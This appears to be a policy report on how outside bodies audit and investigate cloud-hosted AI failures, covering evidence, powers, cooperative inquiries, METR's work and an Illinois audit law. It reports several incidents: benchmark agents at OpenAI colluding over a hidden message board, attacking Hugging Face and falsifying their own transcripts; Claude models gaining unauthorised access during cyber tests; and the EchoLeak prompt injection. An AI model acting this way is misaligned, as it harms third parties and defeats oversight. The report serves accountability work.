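# Outside Audit and Investigation of Cloud-Hosted AI Systems: Powers, Institutions and Cross-Border Access

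## Cloud-hosted AI and the evidence of its failures

A cloud-hosted AI system runs on computers in a remote data centre, and users reach it over a network. Few organisations can train a large AI model or afford the machines to run one, so most rent access. One company, the developer, trains the model, and another, the cloud host, may own the computers. A deployer builds a product on the model or puts one into use. When the product fails, each of these companies has part of the record of what happened, but outsiders, including the people harmed, usually have very little of it.

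An external audit body is a public or private organisation that checks a company's AI systems or practices from outside. How much it can find out depends on what records exist and whether the companies that hold them can refuse to hand them over.

### The path of a request

In a hypothetical case, a hospital in Germany uses a triage assistant, a program that uses new patients' symptoms and measurements to suggest how soon a doctor should see them. A German software firm makes the assistant, but it relies on a model that a US developer trained and a US cloud host runs on servers in Ireland. The model changes, and nobody tells the software firm or the hospital. Over the following weeks, the assistant rates several patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as cases that can wait.

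A nurse starts each request by typing in a temperature, a heart rate and a few words about the patient. The hospital's own systems record who was logged in, what she entered, what the assistant answered and what she did next. Her text goes to the software firm's servers, where ordinary code known as scaffolding combines it with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the firm wrote for the model. The scaffolding may also add blood results, which the assistant fetches through a tool, another program it can call. The firm can log all of this if it chooses.

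The assembled text then goes to the cloud host, where the model produces an answer. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), documents the records of this stage for Bedrock, its service for renting models from several developers. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* describes access records, which identify the caller, the time and the network address. When the model streams its answer piece by piece, they also give the region where it ran, which can differ from the region that recorded the call. Request logs matter more to an investigator because they contain the text of the prompt and the answer. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, request logging is off by default, and a customer that turns it on receives the logs in its own account. In the hospital's case, the software firm would therefore hold the request logs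 if it had turned logging on.

AWS keeps a second copy of some traffic. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the company keeps text from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 models for up to 30 days, during which its staff may review it, but retains nothing from Claude Opus 4.8. Whether a second copy of the sepsis conversations exists could therefore depend on which model the software firm rented.

The developer may see none of this traffic. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS copies each developer's model, and the software that runs it, into accounts that the developer cannot enter. The developer also has no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts. A developer that runs its own service can log the traffic itself. OpenAI does so by default to detect abuse, and its logs may contain prompts and responses. But a customer that wants its requests processed in Europe must have one of four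 special retention settings, two of which keep prompt text out of those logs.

Under one of its European options, Microsoft may process a request in any EU member state while storing data in the geography the customer chose. The phrase "servers in Ireland" therefore does not establish where the model ran.

An investigator who obtained all the records would still have to match them up. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for record-keeping in systems of several AI agents, notes that the evidence of a realistic incident is split between the model provider, the tool provider, the deployer and the makers of the software that connects them. MCP and A2A are two common protocols for making such connections. MCP has no built-in means of audit, and A2A offers only an identifier for linking messages.

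### What an "update" can be

The unannounced update in the hospital's case could have been one of several changes. The software firm may have called the model by an alias, a name that moves to a newer version when one comes out. Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy* warns customers that an alias may expose them to silent changes in behaviour. A fixed version name protects them only in part. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the model weights behind a name, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, stay the same. But it says the software around the weights can change, including the router that sends requests to servers, the safety classifiers and the code that selects each piece of output, and that this sometimes causes small differences in behaviour. The software firm's request logs would show the same model name before and after the update.

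Anthropic has published two accounts of such failures. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. One bug sent requests to the wrong group of servers. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine load-balancing change. The company's tests missed the decline that users were reporting, and its privacy controls kept its engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed.

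In spring 2026 users complained again, this time about Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the trouble to a lowered default for how long the model reasons, a caching bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt that asked for shorter answers. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, and Anthropic took more than a week to confirm its cause. Both accounts are the company's own. Many customers noticed the decline, but they could hardly have traced it to a routing error or a caching bug. An investigator who examined only the model's weights would have missed these causes too.

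In the hospital's case, the evidence lies in these hands:

| Evidence | Who has it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and change history | Developer; the cloud host knows which version it ran | What changed, and when? |
| System prompt | Software firm | What had the firm told the model about urgency and sepsis? |
| Request logs | Software firm, if it turned them on; cloud host, for some models and for a short time | What text did the model receive for each patient, and what did it answer? |
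| Tool actions | Software firm; hospital, whose laboratory system the assistant queried | Did the blood results arrive, complete and in time? |
| Access records | Cloud host and software firm | Who called the model, when, and in which region did it run? |
| Test results | Developer (model), software firm (assistant), hospital (any local trial) | Did anyone test sepsis cases before the update, or after it? |
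| Staff knowledge | All four organisations | Who knew of the change or of early complaints, and what did they decide? |

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through a similar case, in which a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can compare its logs with its prompts but cannot look inside the model. The model's developer can test whether corrupted training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs and must infer the cause from them, so its conclusion deserves less confidence.

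The same dispersal delays discovery. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that no single company can see every sign of harm, and cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. In the hospital, a doctor on the ward would quite likely be the first person to suspect the assistant.

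### What investigators need, and why

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a framework for using such records to find the cause of a failure. An AI agent carries out tasks by using tools, and the triage assistant is a simple example. The framework borrows from aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes, from the organisation down to the error in the cockpit. It sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three groups.

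System factors are development choices that apply wherever the agent is used: its training data, human feedback, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding. The hospital's updated model might have learned from feedback that favoured reassuring answers. Even the developer may be unsure which factors caused a failure. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had seemed beneficial on its own, may together have caused the problem.

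Contextual factors, such as an unclear task, a broken tool, or missing or malicious information, are specific to the occasion. If the laboratory system timed out, the model may have rated patients without their blood results.

Cognitive errors come last in the chain and occur when the agent fails to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. The assistant might ignore a low blood pressure, or mention it without connecting it to infection. It might identify sepsis but still recommend waiting, or reach the right rating but write it to the wrong field on the nurse's screen. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe visible faults in behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind.

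The investigator needs records to choose between the hypotheses these groups produce. The framework calls for activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. If the request log for one patient contains no blood results, the cause is probably in the tool or the scaffolding, and the tool's error records should show which. If the results are there but the answer disregards them, the investigator has reason to suspect the model and should next read the developer's change log. The investigator can then send the same text to the old and new versions. This test requires the exact versions and runtime settings, including those that control randomness, and it must be repeated because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

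Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, are relevant to all three groups of causes. They can contain an explicit false assumption. Ezell and colleagues caution that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer, so an investigator should treat a trace as a lead to check against other records.

EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much investigators cannot learn without such records. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices described it. From those notices, Ezell and colleagues could list likely factors in each group, but they could not establish whether the assistant had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's requests or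 had recognised the difference and complied anyway. They would have needed the activity logs, the reasoning traces and the change history of Copilot's defences to answer that and to judge whether the fix was adequate.

The framework separates what companies should put in an incident report from what they should retain and show to investigators on request. A report would include the model version and redacted logs, while the company would keep the complete logs, including names and other private details. The proposal has a gap in organisational evidence, since its table of useful information has no entry for interviews or managers' decisions. Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve records of approvals, safeguards, assumptions about risk and routes for raising concerns. In the hospital's case, these could matter as much as anything in the model. For example, request logs would not show whether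 the software firm had received complaints from another hospital in the first week and had no procedure for passing them on.

### Audit, investigation and enforcement

An audit is a planned check of whether a company or system meets stated requirements. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, and distinguishes internal audits, done by a company's own staff, from external ones. Outsiders trust internal audits less, partly because they seldom see the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors get deep access to non-public information about developers of the most capable models, so that they can verify the developers' safety and security claims and measure their practices against standards. The proposal leaves out companies that only build on or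 use someone else's model, so it would not cover the German software firm or the hospital.

An auditor who examined the triage assistant in January might have correctly found that it met its stated accuracy for sepsis. Brundage and colleagues accept that a change to a system can make such a finding misleading within days or weeks, and they propose that findings lapse when their assumptions no longer hold.

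An investigation seeks to establish what happened and why after something has gone wrong. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that its findings must survive a challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contractual dispute. An investigator must therefore be able to show where a log came from and that nobody has altered it. The trigger for an investigation depends on how the law defines an incident. Under the EU's AI Act, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, a malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to a death or to serious harm to someone's health is a "serious incident". This definition mainly covers harm that has occurred, so the same fault may fall outside it if a nurse overrules the assistant and the patient recovers.

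Enforcement means using legal authority to make a company correct a fault or pay for it. It normally requires a breach of some rule, but an investigation may not find one. For example, an update may harm patients even though everyone involved followed the law and their contracts. Enforcement can also hinder investigation, because an engineer who expects her answers to lead to a fine has a reason to say less. Some people therefore want investigators and enforcers to work for different bodies.

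### The powers an outside body could hold

Without powers, outsiders work from what others choose to publish. Ezell and colleagues observe that public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, and that these lack the logs and system details needed to find a cause. Developers have such details for their own services but little incentive to share what they learn. An outside body could hold any of the following powers, in roughly rising order of how heavily they bear on a company:

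1. Ask. The body requests information, and the company may refuse.
2. Demand documents. The developer must produce its change history and test results, and the software firm its system prompt and logs.
3. Question staff. The engineer who approved the update must explain what she knew and which tests she saw.
4. Query the model. Investigators send it the sepsis cases themselves and compare the answers, ideally with those of the earlier version.
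5. Inspect weights and premises. Specialists examine the model's internal workings, or enter an office or data centre.
6. Order records kept. A preservation order stops the routine deletion of specified logs and of the old model version.
7. Order a fix. The developer must restore the earlier version, or the software firm must add a separate check for sepsis.
8. Fine the company, for the breach itself or for obstructing the inquiry.
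9. Suspend the system until the company has shown that it is safe to use.

Every step after the first requires compulsory power, which is legal authority to make demands and penalize refusal. A company may agree to some of these steps voluntarily, or a contract may oblige it to. Severity is a poor guide to the order in which to use them. A preservation order should come early, because the host may delete its copy of the conversations while an investigator spends a month negotiating over documents. Suspension can harm patients as well as the company if, for example, the assistant catches strokes that tired staff would miss.

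An authority can use its investigative powers only against people and organisations within its legal reach. A German authority might obtain the hospital's records within days but have no direct way to question an engineer in the United States. US law may also restrict what the engineer's employer can hand over. Querying and inspection also differ greatly in what they can reveal about the cause of a failure.

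### Five views

Some people favour investigation by agreement, in which companies admit outside experts under contract, because they think willing firms share more and share it sooner. Others want the law to require developers to submit to checks by qualified, independent auditors, much as it requires many companies to have their accounts audited. A third group would give the task to a regulator that can compel access and punish refusal, because they think a company with something to hide will not volunteer it. A fourth group proposes an AI equivalent of the boards that investigate air crashes, which would establish causes and recommend changes but leave punishment to the regulator. Others oppose all broad schemes of access and argue for narrow outside powers tied to a specific harm, because every additional person who can read patients' conversations or copy a model's weights adds a risk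 to privacy and security.

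## Investigation by agreement with the company

After a failure, a company can invite outside experts to find out what happened. A contract sets out what they may see, which questions they will answer and what they may publish. Nobody has to establish legal authority over the company first, so the work can begin within days, and national borders matter less. In the hospital's case, a German authority could not summon the US engineer, but her employer could ask her to talk to an invited investigator.

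An employee might also say more to an investigator invited by the company, who cannot fine anyone. The invitation gives no immunity, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the incident described below. But explaining a failure at an employer's request is still easier than answering a summons. The company can also choose investigators it trusts with material that it would fight to keep out of court, such as the written reasoning of an unreleased model.

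Investigation by agreement may also make companies more willing to look for failures and disclose them. Many failures happen during a developer's own tests, where the developer may be the only one able to notice them. If every admission led to a hostile inquiry, a company would have a reason not to look very hard for failures.

Anthropic's recent conduct gives this argument some support. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had found them by having AI search about 141,000 transcripts, the full records of its models' runs. It also arranged for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, to investigate. Assembling transcripts for METR in August led Anthropic to find a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth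 incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An inquiry at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows in unusual detail how such an arrangement works. In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to break into test software through one specified vulnerability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

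OpenAI investigated and invited three outsiders to do the same: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out their findings and the terms on which they worked.

The two sides reached agreement on 29 July, and the investigators were at OpenAI that evening. They had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned about it, whether they tried to conceal their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI added the last question.

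All seven concern the agents and their task. None covers who at OpenAI approved the test, when staff first noticed something wrong or what they decided to do about it. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the quality of the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

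OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model had first gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June, which they had no mandate to confirm. It also told them that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July, which was consistent with the transcripts they saw.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for data, but they could not search the company's systems themselves.

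OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from the published report. The investigators kept the right to outline the terms, and they opened the report with a statement that the redactions had removed nothing important, except where the text notes otherwise. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others.

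### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries. The full set of entries arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators said they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data were.

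On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader datasets, which they marked as optional. They offered to go ahead with the existing material if they could describe its gaps publicly. OpenAI chose to use the existing material and invited them back for 5 and 6 August. OpenAI said a complete set would take much longer to assemble.

During this second visit, the investigators learned that OpenAI had picked the 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how much this had left out, they took a random sample of 100 messages from the board, 15 of which related to the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each of the 15. They found the writers of only three. A more careful search by OpenAI found six, and when the company repeated the test on about 300 messages, it concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. By then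 the investigators had already written two drafts based on this partial evidence.

OpenAI responded by inviting them back again, for 15 and 16 August, and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators repeated their test on 100 new messages. This time they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and attributed six more to agents in the set.

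The investigators made two of their findings only on the third visit, after the two planned days. With the extra data, they discovered that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts, and they reconstructed how hundreds of agents had divided up the work.

This sequence is good evidence for the cooperative approach, since OpenAI twice gave more than it had promised and helped prove that its own first selection was inadequate. But the agreement did not require it to do either. The investigators' main leverage was probably their freedom to tell readers that the data were incomplete. This leverage works on a company that cares how the report will look, and OpenAI had already told the public about the incident.

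The investigators published their findings on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement and about six weeks after the last attack on Hugging Face. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way, and the investigators found that agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark scored them, and less to steal answers. Many wrote that the attack was outside their assignment, and a few hesitated on ethical grounds, but this rarely stopped them. Hugging Face's server logs could have shown the intrusion but not these motives, which the investigators took from raw reasoning that OpenAI handed over voluntarily.

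OpenAI released its own report on the same day. The report drew partly on the outsiders' work, but they did not see it before publication and had no mandate to check it. In an earlier talk at Black Hat, a security conference, OpenAI had disclosed that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The outsiders checked what happened in between, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the beginning and the end.

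### Which limits came from the contract

An official investigator with a warrant would have escaped some of the inquiry's limits and run into others just the same.

The contract set the dates that the investigators could study, and this limit weakened the evidence even for the period it covered. Their copy of the message board dated from 20 July. According to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator rights over a system on which the board ran by 19 July, which probably would have let them delete or edit old messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had done so, but they had no transcripts from those days and could not check. Investigators with the power to choose the dates could have asked for another week of records.

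The investigators could consult the raw data only during visits to OpenAI's premises, which also limited their work. In the published report, they admit that they left without some excerpts they had meant to collect and found one of the agents' experiments too late to learn how it ended. They also admit that they added some episodes to the text after leaving and could not check them against the transcripts.

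Most of the transcripts were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The three investigators could not read 1,300 of them in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data behind an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

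GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The investigators found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch any analyst lying, but were not confident that they would have. They say they are less sure about this incident than about simpler ones that people can examine by hand.

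The transcripts would have been just as long under a warrant. It is less clear whether a warrant would have changed the choice of analyst. A model from another developer would have had no part in the attack, but using one would probably have meant sending the raw reasoning of OpenAI's unreleased model to a competitor. OpenAI seems very unlikely to have agreed to that, and a court might have hesitated to order it.

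Agents had falsified some of the actions recorded in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The investigators found only small, obvious trials and no sign of anything more ambitious, but successful concealment is hard to detect. Most transcripts also lack a small part of the agent's activity, partly because of system resets. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board, and neither a contract nor a statute would have recovered the rest.

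The most serious gap was that the investigators could not use the unreleased research model whose copies made up about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it meant that nobody outside the company could put an agent back in the same situation, change one detail and see whether it still joined in.

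Anthropic's study of its own incidents suggests how much being able to run the model can matter. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Partly because of these experiments, Anthropic withdrew its first explanation and concluded that the model had been reckless and biased in its reasoning. The investigators at OpenAI had the same kind of written reasoning but no means to test it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR wants outsiders to be able to run the models involved and study their training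 data.

### How independent an invited investigator can be

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) described METR and Redwood as independent testing organisations. Neither depends on OpenAI for money. METR's *Updates* reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so $400,000 in credits that can be spent only on analysing OpenAI's data is a small inducement.

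The investigators depend on OpenAI and its competitors for access, as they acknowledge in a footnote. They write that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they were aware throughout that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. These considerations affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but the investigators stand by their substantive conclusions and consider the exercise an excellent precedent.

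The investigators deserve credit for saying so, and their report is not gentle. It describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents knowingly attacking another company. But the admission affects how to read the rest of the report. Readers can see where text was redacted, and the statement at the front tells them whether the redactions matter, but they cannot see any sentence the investigators softened or any doubt they decided not to press. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

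A company will rarely reopen its records to investigators who it thinks treated it unfairly. Investigators who want to be invited back therefore have a reason to give the company a reasonable hearing, and the expectation of one makes the company more willing to disclose. The wish to be invited back also puts pressure on investigators. A contract can reduce that pressure, for instance by fixing their rights before anyone knows what the evidence contains, but it cannot remove the pressure while the company can choose someone else next time.

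Critics object more to the company's discretion over the investigation than to the investigators' work. In a Common Dreams article, the experts Arnold and Llerena write that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they know, the only people who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent." They call for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR.

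The two sides are closer than this suggests. The critics want to keep the investigators but change who sends them, and the investigators do not claim to have judged OpenAI's conduct. A government team probably would not have answered the seven questions better in four weeks. But the investigation left out questions about safeguards, decisions and repairs, and it is hard to see why a company would invite anyone to publish answers that might help someone sue it. Legislators need those answers too. METR's president appeared before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He could give senators an outside account of what the agents had done, but METR had never had permission to assess how well OpenAI responded.

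### What other agreements allow

METR has worked under several other agreements, and their terms vary a good deal. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside their companies might act against them. No particular failure had prompted it. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. According to METR's own summary, reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. Assessing four companies together probably also made criticism easier, since none of them had to face it alone.

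Anthropic has separately invited METR to review its risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. In May, METR (2026) found that one such report, on the automation of AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic continued to invite METR after this review.

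The next review, which Anthropic could have vetoed, appeared in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the company's report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment.

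That same month Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

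| METR's work in 2026 | What it could see | Company's control over publication | What the company held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on four developers, May | Internal models with raw reasoning; non-public evidence | Approved the release of non-public evidence | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted |
| METR on the Hugging Face attack, August | About 1,300 transcripts; nine researchers | Could redact non-public information | Most raw reasoning; some details of the model and systems |
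| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact | Nothing |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic, November | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The two Anthropic reviews at the bottom of the table suggest an awkward trade-off between access and publication. The reviewers could publish everything they wrote when they had little access, but much greater access led to better-informed conclusions for which they could not show readers most of the evidence. Anthropic explained that it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, a reasonable concern that would arise under any law. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers of the November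 assessment still have to take much of it on trust.

Thin access creates a different problem, because an outsider can report what a model did in the tests but must rely on what the developer chooses to add for anything more. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 difficult software tasks, sending it requests much as a customer would. The model did so well that the tests could not establish an upper limit to its abilities. METR judged the model unlikely to be able to automate long research projects reliably, a judgment based partly on a small amount of further information from Anthropic.

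Companies give outsiders more access when the work helps them directly. METR staff have spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic, and three weeks doing the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood. METR reports that they found new vulnerabilities both times. Outsiders with this kind of access also become targets, and attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026.

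The agreement on the Claude incidents looks like an attempt to improve on the one at OpenAI. Anthropic promises METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and has given employees permission to share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, compared with two days at OpenAI. Anthropic intends to allow as much time as METR thinks necessary, although both sides must agree to any extension. As of 23 November 2026, METR's updates page listed no report on the incidents, but that page omits some of its larger reports. The work may also be unfinished, since Anthropic announced the agreement after the end of August. Until METR publishes, the wider terms show what a developer is willing to promise, but not how much of the resulting evidence readers will see.

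### Testing by governments

Governments also test models by agreement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines advanced models for dangerous abilities. In one test, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

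AISI published a report on 4 August. In October it released a further independent report on the same day that Anthropic published its own assessment. AISI was in a stronger position than the visitors to OpenAI had been because it had run the tests and observed the behaviour itself, so it did not have to ask the developer which transcripts existed or wonder how they had been selected.

However, AISI was also investigating its own conduct. It had deliberately left the test connected to the internet, which was its normal practice at the time but no longer is. The safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were switched off for the test. An inquiry therefore has to consider the tester's decisions as well as the model's behaviour, and AISI has an interest in how those decisions are judged. The developer's parallel assessment is useful here as a check on the government's account,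 although it is usually the government that checks the developer's.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does comparable work within the Commerce Department. Its predecessor signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to their models before and after release. A public body that tests under such agreements may have better security clearances than METR and more direct contact with ministers or officials. But if a developer declines to renew, the government's testers have only the access of any other customer.

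## Independent auditors required by law

A developer that admits investigators by agreement can also refuse them. A law requiring regular audits removes that choice, although most proposals still let the developer pick and pay the auditor, as a listed company does with its accountants.

Supporters favour private auditors partly because few people know how to test an advanced AI model, and governments find it hard to hire them. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal proposal from June, would authorise $100 million a year for all of CAISI's work, while METR alone raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. According to a *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, the draft would also let CAISI pay technical experts more than the usual federal scale allows. Brundage and colleagues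 want a mix of commercial and nonprofit auditors, so that the public does not have to rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and agility. They note that companies already share sensitive information, under controlled terms, with financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to attack their systems.

Regular audits can also find a weakness before it causes harm. METR's work at OpenAI began only after the attack on Hugging Face, whereas an annual auditor can check whether the company has fixed the problems found in the last audit. The companies pay for the audits, so auditing can grow with the industry rather than with a public budget. But auditors who depend on their clients' fees have a reason to please them.

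The European think tank interface argues in its *Position Statement* that EU law already requires outside assessment wherever risks are high, from medical devices to machinery, and that very large online platforms must undergo it every year. But AI auditors have few fixed requirements to check against, such as the pressure a boiler must withstand. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, the Center for Democracy and Technology supports outside assessment in principle but warns that it is still very difficult to build tests that measure what assessors want to know. Requiring audits by law would not remove this difficulty, though it can give auditors access to documents.

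### What Illinois requires

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous calendar year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

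The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which centres on the company's "frontier AI framework", a published document explaining how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased model weights, incident response and the risks of models the company uses internally. The developer must follow its framework but decides most of the content, so a company that sets itself a low standard and meets it can pass. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the auditor a reason to compare the company's public claims with its internal records. The duty to have a framework also begins in January 2028, so the first auditors may have only a short record to examine.

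The Act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The model must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also do so in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The faulty triage assistant in the German hospital did none of these. The developer of its model could pass an audit without a fault while the assistant continued to miss sepsis. The Act also does not require the software firm, the hospital or a company that only hosts the model to be audited.

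Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The Act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether free use of a developer's models, which METR accepted from OpenAI, would count. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. No state body licenses or approves auditors, and the Act does not impose the waiting period that Brundage and colleagues recommend for staff who move between an auditor and a developer.

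The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. But it may require the auditor to read them on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and forbid the auditor to keep or remove anything. It may impose these restrictions only to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety.

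OpenAI placed similar limits on what METR's investigators could collect and check. An annual auditor should have more than six days on site, which would make such limits easier to work within. Still, the Act does not require restrictions to be proportionate. The auditor must describe the audit's methods and the kind of information reviewed, but need not list what the company withheld.

The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied. It must describe and explain any material deviations, and may recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. Finally, it must disclose who took part in the audit, what conflicts of interest they had and how the auditor managed them. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

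When assessing internal controls, an Illinois auditor can ask who was responsible for a test and whether that person followed the framework. This could fill part of the gap left by OpenAI's agreement with METR.

The report goes to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask for the report, the developer only has to give them a redacted version. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the redacted information. The Act exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public-records requests, although none of its provisions entitles the state to one.

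### What the Illinois auditor cannot do

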